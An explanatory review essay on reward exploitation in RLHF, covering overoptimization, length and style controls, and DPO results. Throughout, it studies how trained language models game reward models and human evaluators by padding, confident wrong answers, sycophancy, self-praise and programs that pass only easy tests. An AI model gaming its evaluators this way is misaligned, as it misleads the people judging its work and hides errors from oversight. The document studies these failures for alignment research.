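# Reward exploitation that remains after response length and style are controlled

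## Reward models, overoptimization and what it means to control for length

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a language model's answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The score can rise without the answers improving. The best-known cause is length, since people and reward models often favour the longer of two answers, and training therefore yields longer answers. On one account, longer responses explain most of the reward gained in RLHF, or most of the damage when training goes too far. If so, the problem is fairly tractable, because length is easy to measure and correct for. But a model can also gain reward without writing more, by arguing more persuasively for a wrong answer, citing sources that don't support its claims, or endorsing a user's mistaken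 belief (sycophancy).

### From comparisons to a trained policy

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure that turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The team hired 40 contractors, who wrote examples of good answers, and fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate these examples. The contractors then ranked several model outputs for the same prompt, and the team trained a reward model on these rankings, using about 33,000 prompts. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to raise its reward. Papers call the language model at this stage the policy, because it defines a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure fits the model only to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labelers and researchers.

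The usual link between comparisons and scores is the Bradley-Terry model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use it in this form, where $a$ and $b$ are two responses to the prompt $x$ and $r$ is the reward:

$$\Pr(\text{people choose } a \text{ over } b) = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A lead of one point in reward means that people choose the response about 73% of the time, and a lead of two points means about 88%. Training the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. The formula doesn't include the reason for a choice, and the data have the same form whether people chose an answer because it was correct, because it was long, or because it sounded sure of itself.

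Developers then train the policy to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\lambda$ sets the price of moving. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves some variety in the answers. The best possible policy under this objective has a simple form:

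$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\lambda\big)$$

A smaller $\lambda$ therefore means stronger optimization. If two answers were equally likely before optimization and their rewards differ by one point, the higher-scoring answer ends up about 2.7 times as likely as the other with $\lambda = 1$, and about 22,000 times as likely with $\lambda = 0.1$. If the one-point difference was a reward model error, then at the smaller $\lambda$ that error almost entirely determines which of the two answers the policy gives.

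### Overoptimization against a gold reward model

Overoptimization is the stage at which further training raises the proxy reward, the score that training maximizes, while true quality stalls or falls. Measuring it with human raters would require a great many labels at every stage of training, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model instead. They took a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work as the "gold" standard and used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They held back a tenth of these labels for testing and used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimized policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

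They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-N sampling, which means drawing N responses and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases the gold score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these curves fit the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

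The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. For best-of-N, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. Larger proxies and more training comparisons improved gold scores. A KL penalty did not improve a policy's gold score at a given distance. It acted much like stopping earlier, though Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

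Random error alone doesn't explain the fall. If the proxy were the gold score plus well-behaved independent noise, selecting on the proxy would raise the gold score more slowly, but would still raise it. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data, and give length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model would extrapolate the pattern to answers so long that extra words no longer help. They mention seeing such overlong answers in their other experiments.

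The experiment by Gao and colleagues has an important limitation here. It treats the gold model's scores as the truth, so it measures the gap between a proxy and its labels but not any gap between the labels and what people actually want. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this, citing a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. The people who gave that feedback approved of what they saw, so a perfect model of their approval would have contained the same mistake.

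### Correctness, approval and the trained proxy

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish the two gaps by defining three rewards. The oracle reward $R^*$ is what developers want, such as a correct answer, and establishing it usually takes several experts without a time limit. The human reward $R^{\text{human}}$ is the judgment of individual people under time pressure. The training reward $R^{\text{train}}$ is a cheap automatic substitute for their judgment, in most pipelines a reward model. Gao's experiment concerns a reward model that diverges from the labels it was trained on. The robot hand is an example of the gap between $R^{\text{human}}$ and $R^*$.

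A programming task shows how a policy can exploit human approval as well as the trained proxy. Exploiting a reward here means gaining it without the quality it stands for, and does not imply intention. In a pilot study for their human experiment, Wen and colleagues found that evaluators checked a program by writing about 2.4 simple tests on average, without large numbers or complicated strings. They therefore gave a program full training reward if it passed the two simplest tests available for the problem, but counted it as correct only if it passed all the available tests, 34 on average. A program that handles small inputs properly but breaks on large ones would earn the full training reward. An evaluator who tried two or three small inputs would also approve it, although it is wrong and need not be any longer than a correct program.

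A summarizer that is trained on ROUGE, an automatic score for word overlap with a reference text, and produces barely readable summaries has also exploited its training reward, but any reader will reject the result. Wen and colleagues regard exploitation of the human reward as more harmful because people can refuse bad output only when they recognize it. This kind of exploitation should also be harder for a policy to learn, because the policy never trains directly on the evaluators' verdicts and has to find something that works on the proxy and also works on the evaluators.

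### Three ways to control for length

Length control is any method that prevents length from accounting for a difference in reward or preference. Style control does the same for headings, lists, bold text and other surface features. The methods differ in where they intervene.

The simplest way to control for length is to compare responses of similar length. *AdapAlpaca*, introduced in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024), compares each answer with a reference answer of matching length. Concise answers from GPT-4 won 10.81% of human comparisons against the benchmark's ordinary reference and 29.56% against a matched one. A coarser variant averages two win rates, one for cases where the model's answer is longer than the other model's and one for cases where it is shorter. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that this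 needs enough examples in each group. If a model's answers are nearly always longer, the other group is almost empty and the estimate becomes unstable. Matching also controls only for length, so two 200-word answers can still differ in formatting and tone, and one of them may contain an invented fact.

A second approach keeps all the comparisons and adds length and formatting as covariates in a regression. The best-known example is the style control of Chatbot Arena, a public site where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) sets out the method. For vote $i$, let $Y_i = 1$ if the model on the left wins. The vector $X_i$ has a 1 for the model on the left, a −1 for the model on the right and zeros elsewhere, and $Z_i$ holds the differences in style. The regression is

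$$P(Y_i = 1) = \sigma\big(X_i^{\top}\beta + Z_i^{\top}\gamma\big)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model with an extra term. Each entry of $\beta$ estimates the strength of one model when both answers have the same style, and $\gamma$ estimates the effect of each style feature on the vote. The features are length in tokens and the counts of headers, bold elements and lists. Each feature is entered as a normalized version of $(f_A - f_B)/(f_A + f_B)$, so answers of 500 and 520 tokens count as nearly equal (0.02) while answers of 20 and 40 tokens do not (0.33). With all four features in the regression, length had a coefficient of 0.249, lists 0.031, headers 0.024 and bold text 0.019. With these controls, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

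The regression can err in both directions. LMSYS notes that the analysis is observational and gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which makes an answer longer and may also make it better. If it does, the regression may attribute part of the benefit to length and remove a real improvement. The estimate also requires overlap in the lengths of different models' answers. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) raises this issue for the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval, a benchmark on which a language model judges answers to 805 instructions. Unless every model has produced some long and some short answers, the regression has to extrapolate, and AlpacaEval does not check for this.

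A length correction can itself be exploited. Dubois and colleagues, who designed the length-controlled AlpacaEval, cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and left intact only the good ones that were close to the baseline in length. The uncorrected win rate was 3.7%. A naive regression attributed the low win rate to the short answers and raised it to 25.9%, and a safeguard in the final method reduced it only to 12.2%. On ordinary answers, the correction worked as intended. Instructions to be concise or detailed moved the baseline model's win rate between 22.9% and 64.3% before correction, and between 41.9% and 51.6% after it.

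Matching and regression reinterpret preferences after the fact. The remaining approach changes training itself, through the preference data, the reward or the loss function. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) simply subtracted a penalty from the reward for every hundred tokens. They trained a small Llama model with no penalty and with two penalty sizes, using four random seeds for each. The penalties shortened the answers as intended, but they also made the model express more confidence and lowered its accuracy on open-ended factual questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the length penalty caused these changes.

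Changing the training data to remove a bias toward verbosity can overcorrect. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, pairing a wrong answer with a correct one written in either a concise version (171 words on average) or a verbose version (477 words). An older model had the usual bias toward verbosity. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove that bias, picked the correct answer less often when it was verbose.

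Developers may not notice either problem because they commonly test a correction on a fixed set of responses, while the policy goes on to produce different ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set can distinguish a successful correction from one that has moved the pressure to another feature or lowered true quality, even if the tester knows the true reward of every response in the set. Tests on the newly optimized policy's responses can distinguish them if the tester also tracks features other than length. None of the 30 published corrections Lamparth and colleagues surveyed came with the evidence needed to make this distinction.

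### Residual gain and residual exploitation

Suppose that a study has controlled for length well, and that people still choose the trained model's answers more often than the old model's. The preference data do not show whether this residual gain is exploitation or real improvement, even though the length bias has gone. The new answers may be correct more often, or they may be wrong just as often but argued more persuasively. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, observe that a valid proof and a fabricated argument can receive exactly the same score from a flawed evaluator. The two can also be the same length, in which case controlling for length would not distinguish them.

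Residual exploitation is the part of the residual gain that comes without an improvement in true quality. Identifying it requires an independent measure of that quality, such as an answer key, a full set of program tests, or experts with time to check. Another reward model trained on similar preferences, or a second group of hurried evaluators, is a poor choice because it may share the weakness under study.

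Even with an answer key, exploitation cannot be measured by subtracting correctness from preference, because the two have different units. Approval may also rise while correctness stays flat because the writing has become clearer, which is a real benefit. The false positive rate, meaning the share of wrong answers that evaluators accept as correct, helps distinguish this benefit from exploitation. Clearer writing should lower the rate by making errors easier to spot, so if the rate rises, clarity is an unlikely explanation for the higher approval.

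### The uncertain edge of style

All of this assumes that one can tell style from substance. For bold text that is easy enough. It is much harder for a confident tone. Human evaluators plainly respond to tone: *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) reports that they preferred more assertive outputs, and that assertiveness distorted their marking of errors. Reward models show a similar pattern. Fein and colleagues put a phrase of the type "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers and left others direct. A sensible reward model would rank a direct correct answer highest, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, and a direct wrong answer last. All five models tended to score direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones, and their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer carried the hedge. A taste for length cannot explain this, because the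 hedged answer is the longer of the two. (A dislike of length might contribute in the newer models, though the phrase is short.)

A study of residual exploitation could also control for confidence, but the list of style features has no natural end. Chatbot Arena later added emoji and sentiment to its regression, and the ranking shifted again; *Sentiment Control* notes that a positive tone may go along with better answers. Confidence is harder to treat as style, because "I'm not sure" is a statement about how likely the answer is to be right. If a model is confident where it is correct and hedges where it is not, its tone is useful information, and controlling for it takes away credit the model deserves. If the model sounds certain everywhere, the same control removes a form of exploitation from the residual and makes the policy look more honest than it is. Telling these cases apart requires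 checking how often the confident answers are correct, which can't be done by counting surface features.

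## How much of the reward gain length explained in a 2023 study

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) supplied the main evidence for the length-centred account. Other researchers had noticed that answers grow longer during RLHF, but had mostly dismissed this as a side effect of the training algorithm. Singhal and colleagues measured how much of the rise in reward remained when they compared only answers of similar length. They worked with Llama-7B, a small open model, so their percentages describe an early generation of reward models and are best treated as historical results.

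They ran the same procedure on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains 19,600 human comparisons of long answers to open-ended questions. Stack contains technical questions from Stack Exchange, where the answer with more upvotes counts as preferred. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers in each pair, one of them under an instruction such as "generate unhelpful outputs", and the other answer counts as preferred without any human choice. For each dataset, the team trained a reward model. They then took a publicly available model that already imitated example answers (the supervised model below) and trained it further with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm for RLHF.

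The study measured success by the reward model's score and by a preference test from AlpacaFarm, in which 12 simulated annotators built on OpenAI's models choose the better of two answers. Neither measure used human judges, and each test used 500 prompts held back from training.

### Non-length reward gain

The central calculation sorts the answers from before and after PPO into bins 20 tokens wide and compares the average reward within each bin. The non-length reward gain (NRG) is the weighted average of these differences:

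$$\mathrm{NRG} = \sum_b w_b\,\big(\bar r_b^{\text{ after}} - \bar r_b^{\text{ before}}\big)$$

The weight $w_b$ is the fraction of both models' pooled answers that falls in bin $b$. NRG divided by the total reward gain is the fraction of the gain that length does not explain.

In an invented example with two length bins, training raises the average score of short answers from 0.2 to 0.3 and of long answers from 0.8 to 0.9. The share of long answers also rises from 20% to 80%. Average reward therefore rises from 0.32 to 0.78, a gain of 0.46. Each bin improves by 0.10, so the non-length gain is 0.10, and its ratio to the total gain is about 22%. The remaining 0.36 arises because the share of long answers grows by 60 percentage points and long answers score 0.6 higher than short ones.

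The real results under standard PPO (KL penalty weight λ = 0.04) differed a good deal between datasets. The last row gives the ratio for a second set of runs with a heavier penalty (λ = 0.12).

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length before and after PPO (tokens) | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Total reward gain | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Non-length reward gain | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
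| Ratio, standard PPO | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Ratio, λ = 0.12 | 15.1% | 56.5% | 19.1% |

Among answers of similar length, almost none of the reward gain remained on WebGPT, about a quarter remained on RLCD, and more than half remained on Stack. Singhal and colleagues write in their introduction that the improvements disappear in this comparison on two of the datasets, which is fair for WebGPT but too strong for RLCD.

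The 2.0% is less precise than it looks. A bin yields a difference only if both models have answers in it, and on WebGPT and Stack the answer lengths before and after PPO hardly overlapped. The standard ratios for these two datasets therefore depend on a small and perhaps unusual group of answers. The team added the runs with the heavier penalty for this reason. In those runs, WebGPT answers averaged 120 tokens, which improves the comparison, and length still accounted for about 85% of the gain, although the total gain had shrunk to 0.20. Stack answers still averaged 250 tokens, so the heavier penalty probably did little to increase the overlap there.

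Another reason for Stack's high ratio is that the supervised model's answers were already close to the maximum length the team allowed, which left little room to gain reward by writing more. The ratio depends on how much longer the answers could become as well as on what the reward model scores highly.

Like the regression behind style control, the calculation can credit length with improvements that merely accompany it. One sample WebGPT question asks which of four mixtures a strong magnet would separate. The supervised model chose paper cups and plastic cups. After PPO, the model chose iron nails and aluminium nails and explained its choice at length, though not very well. Only the second answer is correct, but the bin analysis treats the change like any other move from a short bin to a long one. Singhal and colleagues accept that optimizing length can be legitimate, since a longer answer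 may be more informative.

### A reward for length alone

If reward models mostly respond to length, one might replace them with a word counter. Singhal and colleagues tried this. They trained policies with PPO on the reward

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

which is highest when an answer hits the target length $L$. The targets were 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. For comparison, they also ran this training without a KL penalty, and in a separate test simply drew eight answers from the supervised model and kept the longest. These are the win rates over the supervised model in the simulated preference test, with mean length in tokens in brackets:

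| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO, learned reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO, length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| PPO, length-only reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length-only reward, a formula that ignores the answer's content, did about as well on all three datasets as reward models trained on tens of thousands of preferences. With 500 prompts, each win rate has a sampling error of roughly two percentage points, so gaps of one or two points could be due to chance.

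The simulated judges may have responded to something other than word count. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons, while the length-only policy averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. On RLCD, removing the KL penalty produced much longer answers and eliminated nearly all of the advantage. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty discourages repetition and padding, which are unlikely under the supervised model, so the policy has to lengthen its answers by being more descriptive. They did not test this. If they are right, training on length improved something other than length, and the judges responded to that.

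In the same table, training with the learned reward model on WebGPT produced answers of 230 tokens, nearly twice as long as the length-only policy's, but the win rate was only two points higher. Length may explain almost all of a gain in reward but rather less of a gain in the judges' preference, which is a reason to separate the two.

### Attempts to weaken the link with length

Results from several changes to PPO support the same conclusion. On WebGPT, standardizing the rewards within each stage of training cut the average length from 230 tokens to 128. The resulting policy still won 49% of comparisons with the standard one, whereas the supervised model won 42%, so it kept most of the advantage with about a fifth of the added length. A direct penalty on length was less successful. On WebGPT and Stack it stopped the reward from rising during training, and on RLCD it shortened the answers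 but lowered the win rate against standard PPO to 44%. (Other researchers have since built a length penalty into direct preference optimization, which needs no separate reward model.) Every modified PPO run that did train still produced longer answers than the supervised model and earned a lower reward than standard PPO.

Singhal and colleagues therefore examined the reward models and found that, among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and reward was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. The preference data are only mildly skewed toward longer answers. Always picking the longer answer matches 55.7% of the preferences in WebGPT, 59.6% in Stack and 63.1% in RLCD.

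To see how a slight preference for longer answers could lead to such a strong correlation between length and reward, the team recorded the reward model's margin on each training comparison over several passes through the data. The margin stayed near zero on most comparisons, which suggests that the model learned little from them. Where the model was confident, people had mostly preferred the longer answer. When it was confident but wrong, it had usually picked the longer answer. The reward models seem to have learned that longer is better from a fairly small set of easy examples.

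One remedy is to balance the data by discarding comparisons until the longer answer wins as often as the shorter one at every size of length difference. On WebGPT, this reduced the reward model's accuracy to 52.6%, hardly better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation between reward and length barely changed, from 0.67 to 0.62. The method worked on Stack, where the correlation fell to −0.09 and accuracy fell from 70% to 61.9% but stayed well above chance. The policy trained on this reward model wrote answers averaging 148 tokens, shorter than the supervised model's, and won 57% of comparisons against standard PPO, whose answers averaged 257 tokens.

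This is the study's clearest case of a gain that length cannot explain. Any bias the simulated judges had toward long answers would have worked against the balanced policy. The result also limits the general claim about RLHF, because on at least one dataset a less accurate reward model that did not favor length produced a policy that the judges preferred.

Shorter answers are not necessarily more honest, though. The length penalty that Lamparth and colleagues tested cut answers from 204 to 170 tokens and lowered accuracy on factual questions from 56% to 41%. Singhal and colleagues did not check whether the balanced policy's answers on Stack were correct.

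### Length-adjusted human preferences

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2024) mainly tested whether preferences from a language model could replace human ones as training data, but they also trained policies on human feedback and had people rank the results. Their RLHF summaries averaged 161 characters, while the supervised model's averaged 132. To adjust for this difference, they fitted a logistic regression that predicts which answer wins from the ratio of the two lengths, then used it to estimate the win rate when the lengths are equal.

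Adjusting for length lowered the win rate of RLHF over the supervised model from 73% to 61% on summarization and from 64% to 61% on helpful dialogue. Since 50% would mean no preference, the adjustment removed about half of the margin on summarization (from 23 points to 11) and about a fifth on dialogue (from 14 to 11). On a third task, where people rated each answer as harmless or harmful, it slightly raised the rate of harmless answers after RLHF, from 76% to 78%.

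These shares are much smaller than the 98% and 73% of the reward gain that length accounted for on WebGPT and RLCD. The results don't necessarily conflict, because the two teams used different models and data and measured different things. Singhal and colleagues decomposed a reward model's score, while Lee and colleagues adjusted people's choices for length. A reward model can give higher scores for extra length that people don't value, and in that case length will explain more of the reward than of people's preferences.

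The human figures also have weaknesses. Lee and colleagues call the method imperfect because it assumes that the regression has captured how length affects preference. They would have preferred to train all the policies to write at similar lengths. They also left another dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, out of the main comparison after finding no meaningful improvement over the supervised model once they had corrected for length. The reported tasks may therefore overstate how much of the gain usually remains after the correction.

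The trained policies often put extra full stops or spaces at the end of summaries, which Lee and colleagues thought might be reward hacking. They deleted these before the human evaluation so that the raters could concentrate on the content. The raters therefore judged a slightly cleaned-up version of what the training produced.

### The untested remainder

Singhal and colleagues claim that longer answers account for most of the reward gain in their settings, and that a length-only reward reproduces most of the improvement in simulated preference. Their evidence supports both claims reasonably well for WebGPT and RLCD. They do not claim that the rest of the gain is real improvement, and their design could not show this because it had no answer key or expert checks. It is therefore unknown how much of the 0.48 non-length reward gain on Stack was exploitation.

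In one of the study's samples from Stack, a user asks how to detect that someone has unplugged the power cord on Symbian, an old phone system. Before PPO, the model returned little more than a list of links. After PPO, it gave numbered steps, a function to call and a piece of code, but the advice was for Android. A reader who doesn't know either system could easily prefer the second answer. One sample can't show how common such cases were, and the second answer is also longer, so it is unclear how much of its appeal would remain if both answers were the same length.

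Results from the simulated judges are inconclusive, since the judges may share the reward model's weaknesses. Singhal and colleagues warn that these judges may favour longer responses, and give more weight to their other measures.

A small experiment in the study's appendix suggests that exploitation can occur without longer answers. The team trained a reward model on judgments of harmlessness, where a brief refusal is often safe. Its scores correlated with length at about −0.3, and PPO did not lengthen the answers. The outputs still eventually "started to look strange", and Singhal and colleagues conclude that harmlessness has its own shallow features. They report no measurements of this strangeness, so the experiment is only weak evidence of exploitation.

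These results also don't establish that overoptimization is mostly a matter of length. Singhal and colleagues deliberately studied training runs that succeeded by the usual standards, with higher reward and higher simulated preference. They did not track true quality through a peak and decline. Their ratios describe how policies gained reward, and a policy that gains most of its reward through length might still lose quality mostly for other reasons.

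### Length in newer reward models

Length has remained a problem in some recent training. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model for creative writing, mainly in Chinese. One version used a conventional reward model that gives each answer a single score. The other used a language model that critiques two answers and then scores both. Answers from the first version were 45% longer on average and contained about seven times as much redundant explanation, meaning text in which the model praises its own answer or argues that it meets the user's requirements.

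Such self-praise makes an answer longer, but it is also an attempt at persuasion, and Jia and colleagues observe that models add it even when the content doesn't do what the user asked. A length correction would treat it like any other extra text. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length, however, because the two versions used different reinforcement learning algorithms and the first sometimes produced gibberish. That first version still received the highest score of all the models compared on WritingBench, a public benchmark.

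Other recent reward models reward length little or even penalize it. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) probed two of them with pairs of answers that differ in a single feature. For length, the effect size (the difference in average reward divided by its spread) was −1.13 for a Skywork model and −0.02 for ArmoRM. The length probe used only three pairs, and the probes for confidence and formatting used two each. Nadaf describes the effects as directional at best. A different test in the same work gave the opposite sign for the Skywork model, since pushing its internal activations in a direction associated with verbosity raised the reward. But pushing them toward confidence or hedging also raised it, so that test may not isolate verbosity well.

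The experiments of Fein and colleagues provide much stronger evidence. In their mathematics test, several newer reward models gave lower scores to verbose correct answers. They also had five reward models score 64 candidate answers to each of 512 general prompts. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and reward averaged 0.10 in absolute value, compared with 0.55 to 0.72 for the reward models of 2023. The drop is large, but its size is only approximate because the prompts and the models that wrote the answers were different.

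On RewardBench2, a broad benchmark for reward models, an older reward model's scores had a 0.611 correlation with answer length. The correlation was still positive, at 0.267, for one of the Skywork models that had overcorrected on mathematics. These figures pool answers to many prompts, and some prompts call for longer answers than others. A reward model can therefore show a positive correlation across a benchmark while penalizing extra words in answers to a single question.

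These measurements show how reward models score a given set of answers, so they don't replace the 2023 ratios. A weak preference for length could still matter under strong optimization. Updating the ratios would require training a policy against a newer reward model and repeating the comparison within length bins, preferably also checking whether the answers in each bin had become more accurate.

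## Overoptimization in models trained with a length penalty

The figures from Singhal and colleagues don't show whether length causes the decline that sets in when training goes too far. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested this more directly in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They removed the reward for length while training a small language model to write summaries, and the decline still happened. Their experiment doesn't identify the cause, and later work on reward models explains only part of it.

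### Direct preference optimization with a length term

The policies in this study come from direct preference optimization (DPO) and two related methods instead of PPO. DPO starts from the formula for the best policy, $\pi^* \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp(r/\lambda)$, and solves it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \lambda \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \lambda \log Z(x)$$

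The constant $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. It depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Putting that difference into the Bradley-Terry model gives a loss that trains the policy directly on comparisons, where $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\lambda \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

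The policy's implicit reward is $\lambda \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, where the original papers write β for λ. This reward is high for responses that training has made more likely and low for those it has made less likely.

DPO also lengthens answers. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained it on Reddit TL;DR, a dataset of human choices between short summaries of Reddit posts. The chosen summaries averaged 37.9 tokens and the rejected ones 35.2, yet the trained policy wrote summaries about twice as long. Park and colleagues therefore subtracted a price α for each token from the reward in the original objective (this α has nothing to do with the coefficients in Gao's curves). The same derivation then gives

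$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\lambda \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} + \alpha|y_w| - \alpha|y_l|\right)\right]$$

The terms in α remove the reward for length. Suppose α is 0.05 and the chosen summary is 20 tokens longer than the rejected one. The terms then add 1 inside σ, so the loss assigns the choice a probability of 73% before the policy has changed. Because length already accounts for much of the choice, the policy gets only a weak push toward the chosen summary, with a weight of 0.27 at the start of training. If the chosen summary is 20 tokens shorter, the terms subtract 1 and the starting weight is 0.73. Ordinary DPO starts with a weight of 0.5 in both cases.

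The correction subtracts a fixed amount per token, so it works properly only if α matches the weight length had in the original choices. It also doesn't adjust for any other feature. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs an explicit penalty function and may not prevent exploitation of features other than verbosity.

### The rise and fall of the win rate

Rafailov and colleagues used models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models. They first trained each model to imitate summaries and then trained it on 92,000 comparisons from Reddit TL;DR. They tested three losses: DPO, IPO, which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a quadratic one that aims at a fixed margin, and SLiC, which stops increasing the margin once it is large enough. The three model sizes, three losses and seven values of λ give 63 combinations.

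The team measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's summary to the human-written one in the dataset, using 256 posts held back from training and randomizing the order of the two summaries. This win rate has a standard error of about three percentage points, so small differences between individual runs mean little.

As policies moved further from their starting point, the win rate rose and then fell. With a weak KL penalty, the summaries were best after only a quarter of the training data, then got worse while the KL divergence kept growing. The 1B model overoptimized almost immediately, while the 6.9B model was more resistant and showed little or no decline with IPO. Gemma2-2B, trained on Anthropic's dialogue data, showed similar curves.

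The formula that Gao and colleagues used for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates well. This is only weak evidence about the mechanism, because their best-of-N formula, a quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence, fitted about equally well.

DPO has a training loss and an implicit reward, but no separate proxy score that keeps rising while quality falls. For DPO and SLiC, neither the loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy in predicting preferences had much relation to the win rate. A developer who watched only these numbers could easily miss the decline in quality.

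### The length-regularized run

For the 2.8B model, Rafailov and colleagues repeated the experiment with the length term from Park's method. The win-rate curve shifted, but it still rose and then fell. The length-regularized policies did better than the standard ones when the comparison corrected for length. Without that correction, they did worse in what they call the "lower KL constraint region", apparently the runs with a weak KL penalty. They conclude that the length term does not relieve overoptimization and might even make it worse. The suggestion that it makes it worse is tentative, because the comparison is a graph for one model size on one dataset. The evidence is firmer that the decline persisted, which is hard to reconcile with the view that length is the main cause.

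An earlier experiment by Park and colleagues, a team that overlaps with Rafailov's, supports the length-centred account. They used Anthropic's dialogue data with λ = 0.1. Standard DPO reached its best win rate within the first tenth of an epoch, when its answers were already almost twice as long as those of the supervised model. The length-regularized run kept improving for two full epochs and ended with a higher win rate, answers about half as long and less than 40% of the KL divergence. Park and colleagues suggest that standard DPO quickly learns to write more and then fails to learn subtler features of the preferences. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) also supports this account, reporting that a different modification of DPO improved performance, especially in reasoning, with answers 10% to 40% shorter.

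These findings may be compatible. Park's regularized run stayed much closer to its starting point than the standard run. Overoptimization sets in as a model moves away from that point, so training may have ended before quality peaked. Rafailov and colleagues compared policies across a range of distances, so they could have seen a later decline. The datasets also differ, and length may matter more in dialogue than in summaries.

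The length penalty could also have caused some of the decline. The best policy under the regularized objective is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp\big((r-\alpha|y|)/\lambda\big)$, so weakening the KL penalty strengthens the length penalty along with the reward. With α = 0.05 and λ = 0.5, ten tokens that add nothing to the reward make a summary 2.7 times less likely. With λ = 0.05, they make it about 22,000 times less likely. If α were set slightly too high, policies with a small λ would write summaries too short to be informative, and the decline would still be due to length, but because the summaries were too short rather than too long. A plot of summary length along the regularized curve would help show whether this happened.

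The judge, GPT-4, tends to favour longer text, which should raise the win rate of the standard policies and lower that of the regularized ones. This bias could explain part of the gap between the two curves. It doesn't readily explain why the regularized policies' win rate first rose and then fell, unless their summaries grew shorter along the way.

A falling win rate means that the judge, GPT-4, detected something wrong, so the experiment measures only damage that the judge can detect. A policy that had learned to make wrong claims more convincing to GPT-4 would have shown a rising win rate, and the study did not separately check whether the summaries were accurate.

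### The capacity hypothesis

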